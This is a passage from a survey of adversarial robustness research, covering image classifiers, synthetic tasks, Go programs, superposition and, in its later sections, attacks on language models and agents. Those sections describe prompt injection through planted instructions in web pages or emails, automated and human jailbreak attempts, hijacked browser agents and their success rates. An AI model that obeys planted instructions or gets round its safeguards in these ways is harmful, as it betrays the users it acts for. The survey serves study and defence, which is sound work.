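Researchers have also tested whether training on very large datasets makes networks robust without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks shift colours, cover part of the picture with a geometric mask, add an unrelated object, or use corrupted or artistic versions of the image. They can change the image by any amount and do not use the network's parameters or gradients.

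On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But networks with more parameters usually had larger training sets too. Fitting both factors together reduced the effect of data to 0.46 points and the effect of parameters to 12.5. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by only about 2 points, compared with 13.5 points in the fit to data alone.

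Image quality also mattered. The attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against a network trained on 142 million carefully selected images. They succeeded slightly more often against the best networks trained on 22 billion images.

We can infer little about the hardness explanation from these results. Ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy under projected gradient descent, even when they cope well with masks and colour shifts, and the researchers note that their trends may not hold for gradient-based attacks. Training on more ordinary pictures seems to make networks more tolerant of unusual pictures, but that is different from withstanding a change computed to defeat them.

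### Which explanations fit the curves?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 30 points as data and compute grew, so the exponential form of the hardness explanation can't explain the errors that training has removed. It could still apply to some of the remaining errors, as in the earlier example of a task that mixes easy and infeasible inputs. The accuracy curves can't rule this out, because no one has trained a network close enough to a plateau to measure it.

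If a shortage of data were the only cause of the vulnerability, more pictures would help and more computing on the same pictures would not. Prach and Lampert's experiment fits this prediction, since more pictures helped at equal computing and more passes over the same pictures helped little. But generated data seem to provide a gain from more computing on the same pictures, from 57% to more than 70%. The two results are compatible if training a generator uses computing more efficiently than repeated passes do. More real pictures would then also help, because they make the same signal easier to extract.

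The method explanation can account for the same gain, since a generator combined with adversarial training is in effect a better algorithm for the original 50,000 pictures. It is harder to reconcile with the scaling law's plateau for perfect pictures, which is as high as human accuracy. If the plateau is real, enough data and compute could overcome any fault in the current method, though the amount needed would be very large. This objection weakens or changes altogether if the formula has a lower plateau or none.

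Polynomial hardness is consistent with every result in this section: the slow gains from more images, larger networks and more compute, the ability to trade one of these for another, and the enormous resources needed to reach human accuracy. But almost any smooth curve with diminishing returns would also be consistent with it, and networks trained without an attacker improve according to similar power laws. The slow gains alone are therefore poor evidence that robust learning is computationally hard in a sense that ordinary learning is not.

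A sharper test would be to train one image generator on 12,500 real pictures, another on 25,000 and a third on all 50,000, then train a classifier on as many pictures from each generator as it can use, and compare the robust accuracy at which the three classifiers level off. If those levels were far apart, the limit on robustness would be the information in the real pictures. If all three classifiers approached the same level and differed only in how much computing they took, the limit would be computing or method.

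## Could the network or its training method be at fault instead?

The CIFAR-10 experiments don't show how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from the network or its training. Researchers have tested networks on several artificial tasks with unlimited examples and a known robust classifier, where the answer is clearer.

### Two spheres and unlimited data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task in which a classifier has to say which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer.

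The researchers trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, showing it each point once. It made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that keeps every altered point on its own sphere, so that the correct label cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A rule that classifies points by their length never fails under this attack, however far the point moves.

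Concentration of measure explains why such rare errors are so close to every point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value exceeds with probability μ. With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, the distance is at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the measured average distance to 0.36 would require an error rate below about 4 in 10¹⁶. So a classifier is robust on this task only if it makes almost no errors.

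A network of a more suitable design managed this. Its single hidden layer squares its inputs, so its border between the classes is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with the equation

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The z's are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes, and training sets the α's. The network classifies every point correctly if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million fresh points, all 500 α's were in that range. With a training set of only a million points, more than 300 were outside it, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points.

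Random points rarely reveal these faults, for the same reason that noise did little harm to ordinary accuracy in the Gaussian task of Schmidt's group. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so only the average of the α's matters. Suppose one α is 1.5 and the other 499 are 0.8. The network then misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if its coordinate along the faulty axis exceeds 0.53, which is about 12 standard deviations from the mean of zero. A random point almost never lies that far along the axis, but an attacker can move a point there. If hundreds of axes are faulty, the attacker can spread the change over many of them, so a smaller change is enough.

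Gilmer and colleagues also started the squaring network from a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss on test points fell further, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The average loss mainly reflects typical points, and training lowered it by making the network worse on rare ones.

Other methods solve the task too. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of inner points are about 1.41 apart, so the inner points form one large linked group. Outer points are about 1.84 from one another and 1.64 from inner points, so they have no links. Classifying new points by whether they join this group is nearly perfect, even under attack.

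The two-sphere task therefore belongs to case 5, the method explanation. The ordinary network received the same 50 million points as the squaring network but stayed vulnerable. Nagarajan and Kolter found another sign that training is responsible, discussed in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021). If you stretch or shrink every training point until it lies on the other sphere, a network trained by gradient descent misclassifies all the resulting points, although it is accurate on new random points from both spheres.

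Errors don't have to be as close on real data as they do on the spheres. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the pictures and is an average distance of 6.59 from a picture. An ordinary network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, and its nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. So the geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away as the network's.

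### Faces with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020) ran a more realistic test in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and sampled new pictures from the two models. The models give the exact probability of every picture, so the most accurate classifier picks the class whose model gives the picture the higher probability. They built 12 datasets of faces and three of digits. The pictures are somewhat blurred but varied and recognisable, and the best classifier is right almost 100% of the time.

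Even the most accurate classifier can be vulnerable to small changes. For example, two classes might both consist of numbers centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The most accurate rule answers "class 1" for numbers within about 0.03 of 0 and "class 2" for the rest, so a tiny change can push any class 1 number over the border. Richardson and Weiss proved that the same happens with images when one class hardly varies in some direction and the other does. If both classes have the same small variation around their typical shapes, the most accurate classifier withstands any change smaller than half the distance between those shapes. Richardson and Weiss used symmetric classes like these for all 15 data sets.

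Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were accurate but vulnerable on all 15. For smiling faces, the average Euclidean change needed to fool the best classifier was 3.14, which visibly alters the face, compared with 0.86 for the network. Changes below about 1.5 are nearly invisible in these pictures. Richardson and Weiss tried deeper and wider networks, longer training and up to a million training pictures, but none of these made a significant difference. Training with TRADES gave a robust network at only one setting, and that network was much less accurate.

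They then trained support vector machines, which look for the border with the widest margin between two classes, on the same pictures. The version with a radial basis function, which scores a new picture by its similarity to stored training pictures, withstood an average change of 2.23 on the smiling faces. A linear version, which can only draw a flat border, withstood 0.58. A wide margin therefore helps only if the classifier can draw a border of the right shape.

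This result rules out all the rival explanations for these 15 tasks, because a feasible algorithm found a much more robust classifier in the same data. The measured changes come from gradient attacks, so they are upper limits on the smallest change that fools each classifier, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap. The artificial faces also suit a classifier that compares distances, because each class is a collection of smooth clusters. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machine was again harder to fool, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 7% lower on average. Richardson and Weiss expect that explicitly penalizing complicated borders could give networks the same advantage, and they don't recommend going back to support vector machines.

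### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Playing the board game Go is much harder than telling two kinds of face apart, and the best programs do it far better than any person. They learn by playing against themselves (self-play), so they never run out of training data. An attacker trains a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of one of these programs by making legal moves, with no perturbation budget.

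*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the most effective attack. The adversary gets the program to build a ring-shaped group of stones around some of the adversary's stones. The program does not detect that the ring is in danger and loses it. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, when KataGo made 4,096 visits to possible future positions before each move. A member of the research team learned to win this way without a computer. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs.

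Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added some games that start from hand-made ring positions to its self-play. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which the adversary and the program took turns to train against each other. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. After each defence they trained new adversaries:

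| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, version of December 2023 | a trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, version of May 2024 | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | a ring attack developed outside the series | 512 | 81% |
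| Vision transformer | an adapted version of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

The new adversary in the first row used 6% as much computing as its victim's training, and the one in the fourth row used less than 5%. The defended programs had learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But that skill did not carry over to the later attacks, where the rings differed slightly in size, position or the stones inside them. People find all these variants about equally easy to deal with.

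Neither weak play nor a lack of games can explain these losses. The convolutional design is not the cause either, because the transformer also lost, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect self-play, because a program whose opponent chooses moves the same way it does is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

Perfect play in Go is beyond any feasible computation, so every Go program may have some weakness that an opponent can exploit. This weakness doesn't look like a computational limit, though, because people can easily explain the defence to a novice. More computing did help against the adversary in the fourth row, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched 4,096 visits instead of 512. But the adversaries in three of the other rows still won often against a program that searched 65,536 visits.

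### Does gradient descent prefer fragile networks?

Some of the fragility is present before training starts. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri studied networks with random weights. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

The simplest case is a network that computes a weighted sum w · x of its d inputs. A random w is almost perpendicular to x, so the size of the sum is only about |w| × |x| / √d. Moving x parallel to w changes the sum by |w| per unit of distance, so a move of about |x| / √d in the right direction reverses its sign. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 1.8% of the length of x. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth behave almost like weighted sums in a large region around each input, so small changes reverse the sign of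 their output too. Extremely deep random networks are an exception because their output is nearly constant. According to their paper, it is an open question whether trained networks keep this near-linear behaviour.

Training then selects one of the many networks that fit the data. Richardson and Weiss point to theorems in which gradient descent favours networks with a large margin relative to the size of their weights, although it may take exponential time to reach one. Gradient descent therefore tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that this tendency can produce a fragile network. When two-layer networks are trained on clusters of data that point in nearly perpendicular directions, gradient descent finds a network that classifies new points accurately but fails under small changes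 to them, even though a robust two-layer network exists.

An example with 100 perpendicular cluster centres, 50 for each class, shows how this can happen. Each centre is at distance 1 from the origin, and we ignore the noise around it.

- A fragile network needs only two units. One adds up the signals of all 50 centres in class +1, and the other does the same for class −1. The squares of its weights sum to about 28. An attacker who moves a point slightly away from all the centres of its own class and towards all those of the other class can fool this network with a change of 0.1.
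- A robust network has one unit for each centre, with a threshold that keeps the unit silent until the point is close. It withstands any change smaller than 0.5, but the squares of its weights sum to about 450.

Both networks classify every centre correctly by the same margin, so a preference for small weights favours the first one. With k clusters, a change of size about 1/√k fools it, so it becomes more fragile as k grows.

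A small change in design can reverse this. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a version that raises positive values to a higher power. They showed that, on the same kind of clustered data and under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent finds a robust network. Raising values to a power shrinks the attacker's many small signals (the cube of 0.1 is 0.001) but has little effect on the strong signal from the point's own cluster.

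These theorems exactly fit the explanation that the training method is at fault. A small robust network exists and is easy to compute from the data, but gradient descent finds a different one. However, the theorems cover ordinary training. Adversarial training minimises a different loss, so a preference that explains why ordinary networks have a robust accuracy near 0% may explain little of the error that remains when adversarial training raises it to 74%.

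### Do robust networks have to be larger?

A network can also be too small to represent any robust classifier, however it is trained. In the sphere task, a squaring network with fewer hidden units than the task has dimensions must ignore some directions, and an attacker can use them. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with 1,000 hidden units, half as many as it needed to classify every point correctly, on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. Its estimated error rates were still only about one in 10²¹ on the inner sphere and one in 10⁹ on the outer one, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal that the network was too small.

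*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which some simple classifier is accurate, even when random noise is added to the inputs, but every simple classifier fails under attack. A more complex classifier is robust, and in some of the examples it has to be exponentially more complex. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for ReLU networks on data whose classes are well separated. A network of moderate size can be robust on all its training points, but to be robust on new points it may need a size that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the data vary in only a few directions, the required size depends mainly on the number of those directions.

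Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some noise that it fits as well. For inputs spread out like Gaussian noise, the steepest slope of the network's output is then at least on the order of

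√(n × d / p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a function whose slope stays moderate everywhere takes about n × d. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters, and the record network has 366 million. But that network trained on 300 million generated pictures, and if n counts those, the requirement is about 900 billion. The right value of d is also unclear, because photographs vary strongly in far fewer than 3,072 directions. We therefore can't tell from the law whether today's networks are large enough.

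A network can also have a steep slope without being vulnerable, because its function can be steep in one remote place and flat near every real picture. Bartlett and colleagues make this point about Bubeck and Sellke's result, and add that the result doesn't explain why adversarial examples are so common or so easy to find.

A larger network takes more computation to train and run, but this is different from the hardness in the cryptographic tasks. If robustness requires a network 100 times as large, anyone with 100 times the computing power can achieve it. In the pseudorandom-function task, the robust classifier is small and fast for anyone with the key, but using a larger network does not help a learner without the key to find it.

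An exponential size requirement is closer to case 2, in which no robust classifier can run efficiently. But the theorem from Li's group is about ReLU networks, while case 2 requires every efficient program to fail. A function that needs an enormous network of one design may be easy to compute another way. For photographs, the speed of human vision suggests that some compact design works. Under the scaling law from Bartoldson's group, the size of the largest networks also accounts for only a small part of the remaining loss.

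### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular to one another. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps rarely cause trouble because only a few features are usually present at once, but an attacker can use all the overlaps at the same time. Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions represents 100 features, and each direction overlaps with every other by 0.2, which is about the smallest overlap possible for that many features. If the attacker shifts each of the 99 other features by 0.05, in whichever direction helps, the network's reading of the target feature rises by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, as much as if the feature were fully present.

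Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer in the data. As Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, superposition and vulnerability mostly rose together. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

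They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, so they compared versions of one that others had trained against attacks of different strengths. To measure superposition indirectly, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each layer's activity using a small number of features. Its descriptions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that those had less superposition. This experiment did not test whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust, and adversarial training could reduce superposition even if superposition were not what made the network vulnerable.

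Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the true class of an altered input is always known. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to represent the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. A formula predicts the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and projected gradient descent found changes almost parallel to the prediction. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for parallel changes and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

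When the researchers gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The network could then give each class a direction perpendicular to all the others, so any change that altered its answer also altered the correct answer. Superposition also explained when an attack on one network fooled another. When the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks carried over, compared with 5% when the arrangement could differ between networks.

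The evidence is less clear for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. In models without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrank the pictures' representations from about 29 effective dimensions to six and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A common training setting can therefore produce superposition without a narrow layer.

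These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but the researchers state that they do not show it is necessary. The sphere task shows that it isn't necessary, because the squaring network was vulnerable there with 1,000 hidden units for 500 dimensions when it had too little data. The low correlation at ten dimensions also suggests that overlap between class directions contributes little to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability, although features in earlier layers may overlap much more.

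Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarial training removes. He repeated the setup of Gorton and Lewis with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while an ordinarily trained network dropped none of them at the two highest levels. But the design makes this outcome likely. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 with his settings, and a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The attacker can therefore erase or invent any weak feature, so a network gains nothing by representing it.

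Superposition describes what goes wrong inside a network, but not why training produces it. If the cause is too few dimensions, the explanation is about network size. Giving each of 100 features its own dimension takes 100 dimensions instead of 20, which is five times as many and far from infeasible. If the cause is a setting such as weight decay, the training method is at fault. Gorton and Lewis expect a permanent trade-off, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one and a robust network would have to give up that advantage. That trade-off resembles the polynomial form of the hardness explanation more than the exponential form.

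### How a defender of the hardness explanation can answer

The failure of one training method doesn't show that another would succeed. We know that ordinary training is at fault on the spheres and the artificial faces because researchers have a better method for them. They have no such method for photographs. The support vector machine that did well on faces was less accurate on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training, the best method known, still falls about 16 points short of people. Gradient descent would also produce a fragile network on the cryptographic tasks, where no feasible method does better, so the fragile networks it produces on photographs could be due to either the training method or computational hardness.

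A defender of the hardness explanation can add that theorists choose controlled tasks that they can solve. Calculating a task's best classifier requires the task to have a simple structure, which often makes that classifier easy to find. The spheres have a one-line solution, and the faces come from models that a computer had already fitted. These tasks therefore show that current training can fail on easy problems, but they were unlikely to include a hard one. This reply is weaker against the Go results, since nobody designed Go to be solvable. But nobody has yet produced a strong Go program that withstands new adversaries, so a defender can say that finding one may be infeasible too.

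Still, the controlled tasks weaken a common argument that robust classification of photographs is computationally hard because defences have failed for so long. Networks also fail on two concentric spheres, where measuring a point's length is enough to classify it, so their failure on photographs is much weaker evidence of hardness than it would be if they failed only on computationally hard tasks.

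## Does the evidence carry over to language models?

In the image experiments and on the two spheres, researchers fixed in advance how far an attacker could move an input and which answer was right. They often cannot fix either for language models. A language model may also work as an agent that reads web pages or emails and acts on them, so anyone who writes a page or email it reads can try to give it instructions.

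### What changes with text

A budget of 8/255 works for photographs because a change of that size seldom alters what a picture shows. Text has no agreed equivalent. The number of changed words is a poor measure of an attack's size, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while someone can rewrite a whole page without changing its meaning.

The attacker's goal is often different too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that image researchers need a budget limiting how much an attacker can change a picture, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the right answer and so isn't an interesting attack. A rule of conduct, such as never helping with a crime, holds whatever the user writes, so researchers usually let attackers write anything. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge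 the answers, but that model can be wrong or be attacked itself. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also argues that robustness is harder to assess than in image classification because the goal is ambiguous and language is complex.

Text also has no counterpart to AutoAttack. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. A low success rate for an automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a good AutoAttack score is for an image classifier.

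Most of the hardness theorems rely on a distance and a fixed label, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. The proof that a hard task yields a one-way function uses a set of allowed changes, one attack program and a classifier that stays correct, but no distance. A version for spam filters, where the attacker may add any text that leaves the message spam, therefore seems possible. But the proof does need a correct answer, and vague rules of conduct don't always determine one. Theorists have also used cryptographic assumptions to prove that separate prompt filters cannot always catch harmful prompts.

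### Model size and training on attacked text

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers so that each input would again have a clear right answer. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several from the more modern Qwen2.5 family. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacker could add a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input. For two tasks, the added tokens could not change the correct answer. For the others, the researchers checked a sample by hand to see whether it had changed. They counted an attack as successful if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

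Model size alone did not reliably protect against attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second.

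Later studies are just as mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three existing networks that score the quality of answers, trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between pairs of answers. The network with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. But *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt, and found that robustness rose with capacity. Models that got fewer than 70% of unaltered inputs right had almost no robustness at any size, so robustness may have risen partly because larger models could do the task at all.

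Adversarial training worked much better than increasing model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. More rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each training step takes more computation in a larger network.

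The protection was narrower than these figures suggest. It carried over to a weaker attack, and larger models kept most of it when the attacker's text appeared slightly earlier in the input, but no model was reliably robust when the text appeared at the very beginning. The defended Go programs also remained vulnerable to new adversaries.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing attackers and defenders need. For any given model, when the trainer doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computing used for the attack. The balance moved towards the defender as models grew. The researchers think defence could eventually require less computing than attack if this trend continues, but that extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they trained.

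### Longer reasoning at run time

A trained image classifier does the same amount of computing for every picture, but a reasoning model can do more if its operator lets it write more intermediate steps before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training on the tasks tested.

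In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. When the attack's strength was fixed, its success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. The rate sometimes rose first, probably because a model that reasons very little cannot work out what the attacker wants. In most settings, extra reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero.

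The results were different for requests for harmful information, where even human judges often disagree about what breaks the rules. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's own policies. The attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request, and answering it might then no longer break any rule.

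They also asked forty human testers to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning it was using. On average, a success took 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Extra reasoning helped, but having to make twice as many attempts is a modest obstacle for a determined attacker.

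Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in openly available models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring 75%. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests barely changed.

Longer reasoning increases the risk if the attacker can read it or if the reasoning itself can do harm. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, a chain of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of revealing it, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose.

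### Results from 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much extra reasoning helps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose the model had to infer from a long text. On average, OpenAI's gpt-oss models responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium effort and 80.4% at high effort. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested whether models keep their answers when a user repeatedly pushes back. Most of the nine reasoning models did significantly better than ordinary ones, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

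The gains from reasoning nearly vanish against a stronger attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an automated attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded within ten tries 48.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier public competition in which reasoning gave one model only a marginal benefit and another a negligible one.

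Developers have nevertheless made some systems much harder to attack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures that Anthropic published in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Planted instructions worked in 31.5% of attempts when the model reasoned and had no separate safeguards. With safeguards, they worked in 0.5% of attempts when the model reasoned and in none when reasoning was off.

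Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5, lists resistance to planted instructions among the model's largest safety gains. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Apart from the Gray Swan test, these are a developer's results on its own product, and attackers may still find weaknesses the tests missed.

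The problem remains common elsewhere. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of attempts on average across several model families. The rate was 41.9% for a small Google model and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's success on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an agent can resist the attacker's instructions and still fail at the user's task.

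### When the model cannot read the input

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, asked why extra reasoning helps against attacks in some cases and not in others. OpenAI's reasoning model had gained little on attacked photographs. On 200 images that earlier researchers had altered by up to 16/255, extra reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39% at the highest level shown. McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning helps only if training has made the model able to follow its instructions on such inputs. They hypothesized that the gain is larger when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the training data.

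They tested this on models that take both pictures and text. Three models of similar design had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each classified the 200 pictures from a list of 30 answers, first directly and then after reasoning in words:

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures, direct | Unaltered pictures, with reasoning | Attacked pictures, direct | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
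|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gain on attacked pictures was statistically significant only for the two models with adversarial training. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points on a harder version of the test, and neither gain was significant. The comparison between the three smaller models is not very decisive, because their gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points correspond to 13, 19 and 22 pictures.

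In the last row, the attack did no measurable damage to the model with extensive adversarial training, so reasoning helped it as much on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones. This suggests that adversarial training made the model robust and reasoning then added its usual benefit.

A second experiment gives stronger support. The researchers used a gradient attack with full access to the model and a much larger perturbation budget, 64/255, and counted the steps it needed to force a chosen wrong answer. They then added text that correctly described the picture and told the model to trust it, repeating the description up to five times. The average number of steps rose from 25 to 63 for the extensively trained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. With a budget of 16/255, the number of steps for the lightly trained model also rose, from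 19 to 27.

These attacks altered pictures, so the experiments provide little evidence about attacks written in ordinary words, which a model can usually read. At a perturbation size of 64/255, a successful attack on the most robust model could also visibly turn a ball into a cube, in which case the model's answer is no longer clearly wrong.

### Too little data, or too little of the right kind?

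The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of ordinary text and the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion, yet both were vulnerable to adversarial examples. The simple explanation that models are vulnerable because they have too little training data therefore looks weak.

Data for the robust task may still be scarce, because the task needs attacked inputs paired with correct responses, and ordinary text contains few of them. A program can attack any training photograph and keep its old label, but for a chatbot somebody has to decide what the correct response would be. Zaremba and colleagues add that trainers cannot know in advance every change that attackers may use, so they train against known attacks until new ones appear. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, a thousand attacked examples were enough to stop most attacks of one kind, but attacks placed elsewhere in the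 text still worked. The shortage therefore seems to be more of variety than of quantity.

The same result also supports the method explanation. Ordinary training on 20,000 examples left the classifiers vulnerable, but a brief change in training made them far more robust to the tested attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) provides another case by comparing successive training stages of one model with 8 billion parameters. Among the versions trained to behave as assistants, the earliest was the most robust, and further training by two common methods made the model easier to attack. The model's size and initial training text stayed the same, so the later training must be responsible.

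### Is a robust answer costly to compute?

Gains from extra reasoning fit one form of the hardness explanation, in which a robust rule exists but takes a lot of computation. They also fit a less interesting possibility, that the model has already learned what to do and extra steps help it apply what it learned.

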